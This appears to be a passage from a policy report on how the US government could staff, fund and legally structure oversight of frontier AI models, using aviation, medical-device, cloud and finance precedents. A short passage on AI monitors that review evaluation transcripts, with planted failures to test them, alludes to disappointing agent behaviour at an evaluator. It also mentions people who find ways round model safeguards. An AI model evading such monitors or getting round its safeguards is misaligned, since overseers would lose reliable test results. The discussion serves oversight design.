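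Rasser wants to supplement CAISI's staff with people on loan from the NSA and the national laboratories. They could start quickly and would bring security clearances and knowledge that CAISI can't easily get through hiring. But the lending agencies would lose them, and they would eventually go back. The Institute for Progress considers such temporary transfers piecemeal and insufficient even for a limited CAISI.

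A more ambitious option is a new national AI laboratory that a contractor would run for the Commerce Department, as Caltech runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* presents freedom from federal hiring rules as the main attraction. Setting up such laboratories has recently taken about 18 months, and the government would still need its own experts to judge the contractor's work. The proposal compares the full version of the laboratory to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of $130 million. That is about $186,000 per person for all costs, so a laboratory on that budget could match industry pay for relatively few people.

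Secure computing would be another large expense. The Institute for Progress budgets computing at 8% of CAISI's staff and overhead costs, or just under $6 million of the $84 million. That would pay for a great many ordinary tests, but probably not for the classified facility Rasser wants if the facility had to store frontier models' weights securely. CAISI could continue to test on developers' systems, but it would then depend on the developers and might reveal what it is looking for.

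AI could reduce the need for staff, especially for reading test records. An evaluator may have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to learn whether it solved a problem properly. Checking only the result can miss serious mistakes, as the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor warned in the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. An AI system could read everything and pass suspicious passages to a person. An agency would need to check this system too, given METR's disappointing experience with AI agents at OpenAI. It could plant known failures in the records and measure how many the system found. The system should preferably use a model from a different developer than the one under test.

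### Competing with million-dollar salaries

Government may struggle to hire and keep the best testers because they can earn far more elsewhere. The Federation of American Scientists reports that AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the pay cap that applies to most federal employees, and pay senior researchers five times the cap or more. Applied to the $195,200 federal salary that the Institute for Progress uses in its estimate, those multiples come to about $390,000 for a new PhD and nearly $1 million for a senior researcher.

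H.R. 9363 would let CAISI hire up to 15 experts outside the normal pay rules, but none of them could earn more than the rate set for the vice president, a little under $300,000. That might attract a recent graduate who cares about the work, but a senior researcher would still earn less than a third of an industry income. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the limit of 15, but withdrew that as well.

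Fifteen salaries of $1 million would cost $15 million a year before overheads. That is as much as CAISI had available in 2026, but less than a fifth of the $84 million budget. The larger obstacle is probably political, since few members of Congress would want to defend paying a tester more than three times the vice president's salary.

Some experts will work for an agency that pays less than industry. UK AISI has recruited more than 100 technical staff, many from leading companies and universities, though its job advertisements in 2025 offered at most about £145,000. According to the Federation of American Scientists, some industry researchers have sought university jobs at much lower pay because they want more freedom. CAISI employs Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI. Burns was also willing to leave industry, and it was the White House, not pay, that forced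 him out.

The objection is stronger for the few people who are exceptionally good at finding new ways round safeguards. An agency could hire some of them as contractors for particular cases, while permanent staff ran the baseline tests and kept the records. Kratsios, like OpenAI, favours "tours of duty" for talented recruits, who could also work alongside permanent staff. If their tours overlapped by several months, they could teach their successors methods that are hard to write down. Either way, the agency would need strict rules on shareholdings, because senior recruits may own shares in the companies they are judging.

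### Signs that expertise is accumulating

A count of completed evaluations reveals little about learning. Forty evaluations could reflect steady improvement, or the same routine test run 40 times. Congress, auditors and outside researchers could look for better evidence:

- **Comparable results over several years.** Staff should repeat some tests on each generation of models and publish corrections when a method turns out to be wrong, as UK AISI did over token budgets.
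- **Predictions with scores.** Before each release, evaluators should write down how likely various kinds of misuse are and how long the safeguards will hold. A year later, somebody else should compare those estimates with what happened.
- **Faster checks of reported bypasses.** If the staff are learning, they should need less time to reproduce a claim of similar difficulty and to say whether other models have the same weakness.
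- **Experienced people on new cases.** The agency could report what share of each team had worked on at least two earlier frontier releases.
- **Fixes before release.** Developers could state which changes they made because of the agency's findings, as they already credit some outside testers in system cards.

Each of these measures could mislead on its own. Evaluators who want good scores might predict only what they are already sure of, and staff who stay for years may still have poor judgement. Bypasses may also get harder to reproduce as safeguards improve, so an agency should compare how long it takes to reproduce them with how long a private evaluator takes on the same cases.

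Some of the evidence would have to stay classified, but an inspector with clearance could score the secret predictions and publish the totals. If the totals had not improved after two or three years, Congress would have good reason to doubt that the agency was learning from its cases. If CAISI recorded predictions during its past evaluations, an inspector could start with those.

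## Capture, political misuse and legal limits

An expert agency could still misuse its power over model releases. Some critics therefore oppose any new gatekeeper for frontier models, whether a government agency or a private body under government supervision.

### The case against a new gatekeeper

A developer earns nothing from a new model until it is released, so whoever controls releases can demand concessions that have little to do with safety. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, an article for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, Loesel (2026) expects such demands to grow. Officials might first ask a developer to show that its model won't help users build a cyberweapon, and their successors could ask the developer to explain why the model disagrees with federal policy.

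Loesel's example is China, where the government began registering internet platforms' algorithms in 2022 and added security assessments for public AI services in 2023. Loesel says this started as a light check after deployment, but regulators later withheld approval until a model reflected "core socialist values". China censored the internet long before it had these rules, so its experience is weak evidence of what American officials would do, although American developers would depend on approval just as much.

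David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser until March and now chairs a White House council on science and technology, expects something similar from the Democrats. In Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), he predicts a federal AI department that would hold back models until developers addressed its concerns about misinformation. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is as worried about the present administration. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is reportedly investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, and it also intends to treat ideological bias in AI as a deceptive business practice. An official who disliked a model's political slant could use a safety investigation as leverage. Each party would eventually control any gatekeeper the other had set up, so the argument doesn't depend on which party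 one distrusts.

A gatekeeper might also protect the companies that asked for it. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reports that Sacks called the FINRA-style proposals "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Delays would hurt a start-up with one product more than Anthropic, which could keep selling its older models while it waited. Sacks also compared the proposed reviews to drug and aircraft approvals, which take years. That seems exaggerated for reviews with a 30-day limit, though an understaffed agency might press Congress for more time.

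In October Sacks objected to a bill drafted by Anthropic that would treat models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his warning that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold catches smaller companies over time. Anthropic's June framework reduced this problem by covering only companies that also had high revenue or research spending.

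### What the critics would do instead

Loesel would rely on voluntary testing, with developers giving CAISI any model with materially new abilities a few weeks before release. This wouldn't require new legislation. Sacks relies more on existing law. In a September post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they could slow down without anyone's permission and already faced enormous product liability if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack. Cato wants limits on the government itself, including published criteria and reasons, and a way to appeal.

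Voluntary testing is useful, but it gives the government information without limiting what officials do with it. CAISI already had testing agreements in June, and they didn't stop Lutnick. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful about harms that victims can trace to them and that they can afford to pay for. Liability works much less well for a biological attack that kills thousands of people, because the damages could exceed everything the developer owns.

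Sacks is also less opposed to gatekeeping than the September post suggests. The day after the June order, Sacks defended it and said the next move was Anthropic's. Cato is more consistent, since it would restrain the powers officials already have. But the president is unlikely to give up those powers voluntarily, so Cato's limits would probably require an act of Congress, as a new agency would.

### Is the current system any safer?

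Rasser replies that the improvised system is itself open to capture. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the company's finding about Fable 5 to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the government acted against a competitor's product within about a day. Officials published no independent check of the finding. Rasser concludes that a statutory agency would be strictly less risky than a system that depends on executives' personal access to cabinet secretaries.

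Personal hostility may also have played a part. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, had called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex" during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Michael is now vice chair of a White House task force on superintelligence. According to Cato, he has said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that doesn't "cooperate", a condition vague enough to cover almost any disagreement.

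The legal scholar J. Benton Heath had warned of this kind of discretion before the June letter. In *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026), Heath objected that the executive order bypassed ordinary rule-making and accountability in the courts.

"Strictly less" still goes too far. An agency would review every major release, so companies would have more opportunities to influence it and more reason to try. It would also add to the improvised powers instead of replacing them, unless Congress also restricted export controls. Rasser's reply is convincing against people who think doing nothing keeps politics out of access decisions, but it doesn't show that any particular agency would be safe.

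### How each arrangement could fail

| Failure | Proposed safeguard | Would it have force? |
|---|---|---|
| Industry influences an agency | Waiting periods before officials take industry jobs; money from Congress instead of fees | Yes against personal and financial interests; less against dependence on developers for information |
| A president orders an agency to punish or favour a developer | Fixed terms for its leaders | Very little, since the president can probably dismiss them |
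| | Court review and expiry dates | Yes against unjustified restrictions; almost none against favours |
| Certifiers please paying clients | Several competing certifiers | Only if developers can't choose among them |
| | Funding that the developer doesn't control | Yes, if the developer also can't choose or dismiss the certifier |
| Incumbents write the rules | A board with an independent majority | Yes, unless industry can block independent candidates |
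| | A supervisor that decides which companies the rules cover | Yes against incumbents; it gives politicians more influence |

Expiry dates are unusually robust because they take effect automatically. An order that lapses after 30 days ends without a lawsuit or a change of mind at the White House. Officials could renew it, but they would have to find a reason each time. Rasser would apply the same idea to the whole agency. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would review it, and it would close on a set date unless Congress reauthorised it. That would let Congress close a captured agency, but it would also give developers a deadline around which to lobby for closing a strict one.

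Funding involves a similar trade-off. Rasser wants appropriations instead of industry fees, which would better protect the body from industry influence. Thomas proposes a levy on computing power, which would better protect it from political influence, especially since the law would set a minimum and a maximum for the levy.

Most of these safeguards protect developers from unjustified restrictions, and far fewer protect the public from unjustified approvals. If a president told an agency to approve a friendly company's dangerous model, the company would have no reason to appeal, and there would be no restriction to expire. The main protection would be a requirement that the agency publish its findings, because the president would then have to overrule its test results in public. This would work only if the law set a deadline for publication and barred political appointees from editing the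 findings.

### Is access to a hosted model an export?

Much of the June order's legality depends on what counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the "deemed export" rule, which treats someone in the United States who releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner as exporting it to the foreigner's home country. It is unclear whether Anthropic releases its technology when a foreigner types a prompt and receives an answer.

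The Commerce Department's export rules suggest that using Fable doesn't count as a release of its technology. In 2016 the department said that potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. A Fable user similarly never sees the model's weights or source code, which stay on Anthropic's servers.

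Commerce could reply that foreign companies can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation that Anthropic has often complained about. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make access to object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a chatbot one.

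The order had a stronger legal basis for covering Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights than for covering every foreigner. The regulation it cited concerns military-intelligence users from a limited set of countries, including Russia and China. Officials might instead have argued that particular answers were controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to build a restricted item, but Lutnick's letter named the models themselves.

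Emergency economic powers would probably not have helped. The Berman Amendment to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act stops the president from using the Act to restrict "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

### The case that ended without a ruling

A court could have settled some of this. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reports that Legion LegalTech, a Californian legal software company, sued on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access. The company asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the complaint accused the government of exceeding its export-control and emergency powers.

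Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to a notice from its law firm, Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No judge had ruled on the order's legality. It is still unclear what would stop the government from doing the same to OpenAI, a question Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, had raised, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

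Anthropic wasn't a party to the case and publicly thanked the administration for working on a solution. A developer has good reason not to sue officials while it is negotiating with them for the return of its main product. It may sue over a more lasting threat, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, a divided appeals court panel let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its supply chain, and Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider.

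Legion's suit shows that a customer could still argue in court that Commerce lacked the legal power to act, even if the government doesn't publish its reasons. Cato's claim that a company can't go to court without those reasons is therefore too strong. But without the government's evidence, it would be much harder to argue that the finding was wrong. Court review of a short restriction is also useful only if it is fast, so Congress could require a first hearing within days.

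### Did Congress give officials this power?

Under the *major questions doctrine*, courts expect officials who claim a power of great economic or political importance to show that Congress clearly granted it. Rasser considers the doctrine central to the Supreme Court's February 2026 decision to strike down tariffs the administration had imposed under emergency powers. Legion also used the doctrine to argue against the June order.

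The argument seems fairly strong. Congress passed the export-control statute in 2018, years before anyone sold access to a model like Fable 5, and Lutnick used it to withdraw a product from customers worldwide. The government could answer that the statute exists to control sensitive technology for national security.

The doctrine does not prevent Congress from creating a new agency if it states the agency's powers clearly. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that a system for approving models would need new legislation for this reason. If the law were vague, for example telling the agency only to "ensure AI safety", a court might refuse to read it as permission to block releases.

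### Speech and prior restraint

The First Amendment bars the government from abridging freedom of speech, and courts are especially hostile to *prior restraint*, which stops speech before anyone hears it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the First Amendment protects AI models or their output.

Scholars disagree mainly about whether protected speech needs a human speaker. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, and that a developer makes protected editorial choices when it selects training data and designs guardrails. An essay in Lawfare goes further and treats language models as a form of "pure speech". On the other side, Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* points out that ChatGPT may name Paul as the best Beatle even if its user and everyone at OpenAI disagree, which makes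 it hard to say whose opinion that is. Salib takes a middle position in the Washington University Law Review, comparing rules on AI outputs with rules on loudspeakers. Loudspeakers get some protection because people use them to speak.

Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people create with a model, but not the model's weights. They rely partly on *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about encryption software, although the decision isn't binding precedent. The appeals court distinguished source code, which programmers read, from object code, which only instructs a machine. Weights are more like object code, since people don't communicate by reading billions of numbers.

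If the First Amendment does apply, its demands depend on what the government restricts:

- **A ban on publishing particular information.** In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Under the test that Mark and Scher take from it, the government must show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage.
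- **A restriction based on content.** The government needs a compelling reason and a narrowly tailored rule. A test for biological weapons instructions would probably fall here.
- **A restriction that ignores content.** The rule must be substantially related to an important public interest. Courts have upheld several software regulations on this basis because they were aimed at what the code does.

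A system that licenses speech must also have four procedural safeguards, unless it is neutral about content and regulates only the time, place and manner of speech. The table applies these safeguards to the June order and to the emergency powers in two proposals.

| Safeguard | June order | Rasser's agency | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear criteria | None published | Four levels of severity, loosely defined | A defined number of casualties or amount of damage |
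| Prompt decision | No published deadline | 72 hours, then 30 days | Verifiers must refer imminent risks within 72 hours; orders expire |
| Court review | Not mentioned; a customer sued | Yes | Yes, after a hearing |
| Government must justify the restriction | No; Anthropic had to seek a licence | Yes | Yes, if the developer asks for a hearing |

Mark and Scher think a well-designed approval system would probably survive a First Amendment challenge. Both work for organisations concerned with AI risk, but *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) gives their view some support. In that case, the Supreme Court let the government ban even training in peaceful conflict resolution for designated terrorist groups, without proof that the groups planned an imminent attack on the United States. If the government can restrict speech to prevent such indirect harm, it can probably restrict a model that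 gives detailed help with a biological weapon.

The First Amendment would give developers better protection against the political censorship that Sacks and Cato fear. A regulator that blocked a model because of the slant of its answers on immigration would be discriminating by content without a compelling security reason. But it could hide that motive behind a safety concern, so a court would need to see the test results. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system for weights, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This seems sensible because the protections would make arbitrary decisions harder even if courts decide that weights are not speech.

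### Giving public power to private bodies

The *private nondelegation doctrine* limits how much government power Congress can hand to private organisations. Thomas explains that a self-regulatory body's rules can't take effect without government approval. Some courts have indicated that the government supervisor must also be able to edit the rules. Thomas would also give the supervisor its own enforcement powers, because letting only the private body enforce the rules would raise the same legal problem.

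The doctrine poses little difficulty when certification is voluntary. Ball's system is close to this, although its certificates would have the legal effect of blocking some lawsuits. The verifiers in the FRONTIER Act also seem fairly safe, because they report and recommend while Commerce issues the orders. The difficulty would be greatest if Congress banned uncertified models and made a private body's refusal to certify final. To fix this, Congress would have to let an official review refusals, and that official could face the political pressure that a private body was supposed to avoid.

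### Can a president fire the regulator?

Rasser's first safeguard is fixed, staggered terms for the agency's leaders. The Supreme Court removed most of the legal support for this safeguard in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), decided on 29 June, more than three weeks before Rasser's article appeared. President Trump had dismissed two members of the FTC without giving any of the reasons the law required. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the law's protection against dismissal violated the separation of powers. It overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed such protection.

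The reasoning covers officials who exercise executive power. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), that power includes issuing binding rules for private parties, deciding cases against them and suing them in the government's name. An agency that could block a frontier model would almost certainly exercise such power.

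The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, ruling against the president's dismissal of a Federal Reserve governor. The Congressional Research Service reads the decision as upholding the governors' protection from removal because of the bank's distinct history. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* calls it a narrow ruling that the administration hadn't let the governor argue her case. On either reading, a new AI agency couldn't claim the same history.

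Congress still has other ways to restrain a president. It could require Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members present, or a supermajority vote on a board divided between the parties. If restricting a model took four of five votes, and the president's party could hold only three seats, at least one member of the other party would have to agree. But a president could dismiss that member and leave the seat empty, so the rule would have to require four votes however many seats were filled. A four-vote rule would slow a 72-hour emergency review, and it wouldn't stop a president from blocking a justified restriction.

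*Slaughter* leaves Congress more room to protect the independence of a body that only tests and reports. The Court said that an agency with no executive power need not fall under the rule, though it didn't define the limits of that power. Congress might therefore be able to protect the leaders of an evaluation centre from dismissal while leaving access decisions to an official who answers to the president. Compulsory access to developers' models could weaken the case for this protection, because a court might treat forcing a company to cooperate as an exercise of executive power.

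### Where the limits fall

| Legal limit | Agency created by statute | Private certifiers | Officials acting without a new statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control law | Little effect; Congress can grant the power directly | No effect | Strong objection to controlling hosted models |
| Major questions | Little effect if the statute is clear | Little effect | Strong objection to broad shutdowns |
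| First Amendment | Requires careful procedures and narrow criteria | Applies if the law requires a certificate | Serious risk, because the procedures are missing |
| Private nondelegation | No effect | Strong objection to final, binding private decisions | No effect |
| *Slaughter* | Weakens independence but doesn't prevent an agency | Reaches them through their supervisor | No effect; officials already answer to the president |

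Congress can create an agency or use private testers within these limits. An agency's main legal problem is that it can't be both powerful and independent of the president. Private bodies can keep more independence, but only if a government official makes the final decision on anything binding. Acting without a new statute is the most legally doubtful option, but the US government used it to restrict two developers' models in 2026, and no court has ruled on whether that was lawful.

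## The record in other industries

Both sides of the dispute cite older industries as precedents. Amodei compares AI review to aircraft regulation, Hassabis wants a version of FINRA, and one option from Mitch and colleagues extends the US government's security programme for cloud services. In most of these systems, private reviewers do much of the checking and a government office oversees them. Export licensing and foreign-investment review are the main exceptions, because officials judge each case themselves.

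### Aviation: checking your own aircraft

Elias (2021) explains in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an aircraft's design, then the manufacturer's production system, and finally each finished aircraft. The FAA has delegated part of this work to industry for more than 50 years. It used to appoint its delegates individually, but under a programme in full operation since 2009, a manufacturer runs a unit of its own employees who check compliance on the FAA's behalf. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

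The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017. The plane's flight-control software included a new function, MCAS, that relied on one sensor at a time and could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The FAA originally planned to do most of the checking itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before approval, it had delegated 79 of 91. It had also handed over safety documents on MCAS that it had first kept to review itself. The FAA's Boeing office had about 45 employees to oversee some 1,500 Boeing delegates. Only 24 of those employees were engineers, or roughly one engineer for every 60 delegates.

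The committee's staff concluded that FAA specialists would probably have seen the danger if they had known the details of MCAS. Nobody can prove this, but the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General reported in 2021 that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, so the 737 MAX was validly certified despite having a fatal flaw.

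Boeing's delegates had divided loyalties, since the company paid and supervised them. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure. Some knew of safety problems and raised them inside Boeing but did not tell the FAA, because no rule required it. The FAA's independence was also in doubt. The House staff describe two cases, on rudder cables and lightning protection, in which senior FAA managers overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour.

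The review was also too narrow. Boeing presented the 737 MAX as a new version of a design from 1967, so certification focused on the changes and the parts they affected. Engineers treated MCAS as a small addition and gave too little thought to how it would interact with other systems and with startled pilots. A certifier that retests an AI model only where its developer reports a significant change could make the same mistake.

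While delegation was in place, however, US airlines flew more than 10 million flights a year from 2010 to 2018 and had one passenger death in total. This is good evidence that a heavily delegated system can be safe, but much weaker evidence about delegating the review of something new, because most of those flights used designs that engineers had understood for decades.

### What the 2020 reform changed

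Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. According to Elias, its main changes included the following:

- From 2022, the FAA approves or rejects each person a manufacturer nominates as a delegate.
- The FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates a system safety assessment.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about a design, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.
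- Nobody may put undue pressure on a delegate, and the FAA may not pay its staff bonuses for meeting certification deadlines.
- Congress authorised $27 million a year for three years to recruit and keep engineers and other specialists.

These changes addressed most of the known causes, but results came slowly. The Act also required an outside panel, which held more than 250 interviews. Its report, FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, concluded that Boeing's reorganised unit gave managers fewer chances to retaliate against delegates, but that managers could still do so through salaries and the rankings that decide who loses work first.

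In January 2024, a panel blew out of a two-month-old 737 MAX shortly after take-off because of a production failure. The FAA was supposed to catch such failures by auditing factories. Over three years it carried out more than 300 audits at Boeing and its suppliers, when its own policy required 54. The Department of Transportation OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) still judged this oversight ineffective.

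The reasons are relevant to the design of an AI agency. FAA inspectors largely chose what to audit, and often chose processes they already knew. They rarely visited outside the weekday first shift, although Boeing did some tasks only at other times. When they assessed risk at one plant, they didn't ask for Boeing's data on which areas and shifts produced the most faulty work. Final assembly of the 737 and 787 involves more than 6,800 processes, so even if every audit had covered a different one, the FAA would have seen only about one in 20. It also kept no complete list of the processes it had audited.

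The auditors also found that the FAA had no criteria for returning the powers it had taken from Boeing. In 2019 it had stopped Boeing from issuing the final certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for 787s. In September 2025 the FAA began a test in which it and Boeing issued certificates in alternate weeks. After eight months of data, the FAA announced that both had made comparable findings on production quality, and it returned the work to Boeing in July 2026 (FAA, 2026).

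An AI supervisor could use this method by having its own staff and a private certifier assess similar products in turn. The comparison is limited because Boeing knew that the FAA was watching, and the FAA published no figures with its announcement. Alternating by week also suits a factory that finishes aircraft continuously much better than a developer that launches a few major models a year.

Like frontier AI, aviation has few manufacturers, complicated products and experts who mostly work for industry. But the FAA mainly protects passengers from accidents, while officials restricting an AI model may be worried about deliberate misuse.

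### Medical devices: the announced visit

In the European Union, the maker of a high-risk medical device chooses and pays a private certifier, called a *notified body*. National authorities decide which organisations may do this work. The German company TÜV Rheinland was the certifier for Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French breast implant manufacturer.

The French manufacturer PIP filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel described in its approval documents. According to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, the certifier visited the manufacturer eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then, about 300,000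 women worldwide had PIP implants.

The Court held that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not comply. This leaves a gap, because a certifier that makes none of these checks is unlikely to find such evidence.

The US Food and Drug Administration inspected PIP's factory in 2000 and sent the company a warning letter about its manufacturing. This suggests that an inspector with enforcement powers could find serious problems at a company whose European certifier was satisfied. But the inspection concerned implants filled with salt water, so it doesn't prove that a government inspector would have found the silicone fraud.

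In 2013 the European Commission told medical device certifiers to make unannounced visits to manufacturers. A stricter regulation, adopted in 2017 and applied from 2021, requires certifiers to carry out a surprise audit of each manufacturer at least once every five years. It also requires teams of European and national officials to assess the certifiers.

The tighter rules created a backlog. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted about 8,100 applications under the new regulation, but certifiers had issued only about 2,000 certificates. Because hospitals might otherwise have lost products they needed, the EU extended its deadlines in 2023, to as late as 2028 for some devices. Stricter oversight of certifiers can therefore cause the kind of delays that people usually blame on government agencies.

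The French breast implant maker PIP showed its certifier a different product from the one it sold. An AI developer could do the same by giving testers a version with stronger safeguards than customers get. For a hosted public model, a supervisor could catch this fairly cheaply by opening ordinary customer accounts and running the same tests without telling the developer. This wouldn't work for models that developers use only internally, or for a model that only vetted organisations can use, unless one of those organisations agreed to help.

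### Cloud security: reusing the evidence

The US government set up the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) in 2011 so that agencies wouldn't each have to investigate the same cloud service from scratch. An accredited private assessor tests the service against government security requirements. Officials review the results, and other agencies can reuse them. Each agency still decides whether the service is suitable for its own data. The sector-based approach to AI would divide the work similarly, with shared tests and separate decisions about each use.

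The problem with FedRAMP has been the difficulty of obtaining authorisation. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2019 that 15 of the 24 agencies it surveyed sometimes used cloud services without a FedRAMP authorisation, including one agency that used 90 of them. In 2024 GAO found that the agencies' use of authorised services had grown by about 60% in under four years, but that obtaining an authorisation cost anywhere from tens of thousands of dollars to millions. Anthropic or OpenAI could easily afford the higher figures, but they could keep out a small company that builds products on their models.

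In March 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the programme, announced a redesign called FedRAMP 20x. It replaces much of the written documentation with automated checks, and a company no longer needs a federal agency to sponsor its application. That summer, the GSA said it had already authorised 114 services in the fiscal year, more than twice the previous year's total, and that the wait for its final review had fallen from over a year to about five weeks. Most of those services went through the older process, so the early gains came more from clearing a backlog than from automation.

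The speed and number of authorisations are weak evidence of security. In 2023 a hacking group linked to China broke into Microsoft's Exchange Online, an email service with a FedRAMP authorisation, and reached the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated the breach, blamed a series of avoidable failures at Microsoft. It recommended that FedRAMP re-examine older authorisations periodically and hold special reviews after serious incidents. AI certificates would need similar triggers for retesting.

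### Finance: FINRA and the rating agencies

FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, has 12 public governors and 10 from industry on its board, according to Thomas. Its supervisor, the SEC, can rewrite FINRA's rules but rarely does. A majority of public governors may not be enough to keep a board focused on public priorities. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns of "composition drift", in which the public governors' conflicts of interest gradually move a board away from those priorities.

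In a fraud run by the financier Allen Stanford, his brokers sold about $7 billion of certificates of deposit from a bank in Antigua, promising returns that the bank could not have earned honestly. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, did not stop the sales. A committee of its own board reported in 2009 that at least five sources had given it credible warnings between 2003 and 2005.

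The SEC, the government overseer, did no better. In 2010 its inspector general found that examiners in the Fort Worth office had suspected Stanford's firm of fraud since 1997. They examined the firm four times in eight years and reached much the same conclusion each time. Enforcement staff didn't pursue the case seriously until late 2005, partly because managers preferred quick, simple cases that improved their statistics. The SEC finally sued in 2009. The examiners had built up from case to case the expertise that supporters of a standing authority want, but the people with the power to act didn't use it.

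Evidence on FINRA's everyday performance is also mixed. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, found that about 7% of financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. Many who lost their jobs after misconduct found new ones in the industry within a year. But the researchers could measure this only because FINRA publishes advisers' disciplinary histories, and publishing such records makes a body's own failures easier to find and correct. Since 2022, FINRA has been able to make firms with many past offenders set money aside for future claims.

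Credit-rating agencies are a less favourable example of private certification. They grade bonds by the risk that the issuer won't repay, and since the 1970s the large agencies have mostly charged the issuer for the rating. Regulations often let banks and funds treat highly rated bonds as safe, so a top rating was valuable even to buyers who doubted it. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the 2008 crisis for Congress, reported that in 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. Of the mortgage securities given the top rating that year, 83% later lost it.

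A collapse in house prices explains some of those downgrades, but charging issuers seems to raise ratings in calmer times too. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, examines the early 1970s, when Moody's already charged issuers and Standard & Poor's still charged investors. Moody's gave the same bonds higher ratings on average. Once Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose to match.

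Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), found that as Fitch, a third credit rating agency, gained market share, the two established agencies issued higher ratings that predicted defaults less well. This casts doubt on Ball's hope that competing certifiers would improve one another. The comparison isn't exact, because under his proposal certifiers could lose their licences, and the rating agencies faced no close equivalent.

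The SEC could do little about poor ratings because a 2006 law barred it from regulating credit rating agencies' methods. In 2010 Congress required annual examinations of the agencies and told regulators to stop relying on ratings in their rules. It kept the ban on regulating methods, and issuers still pay the agencies that rate their securities.

### Case-by-case decisions: exports and investment

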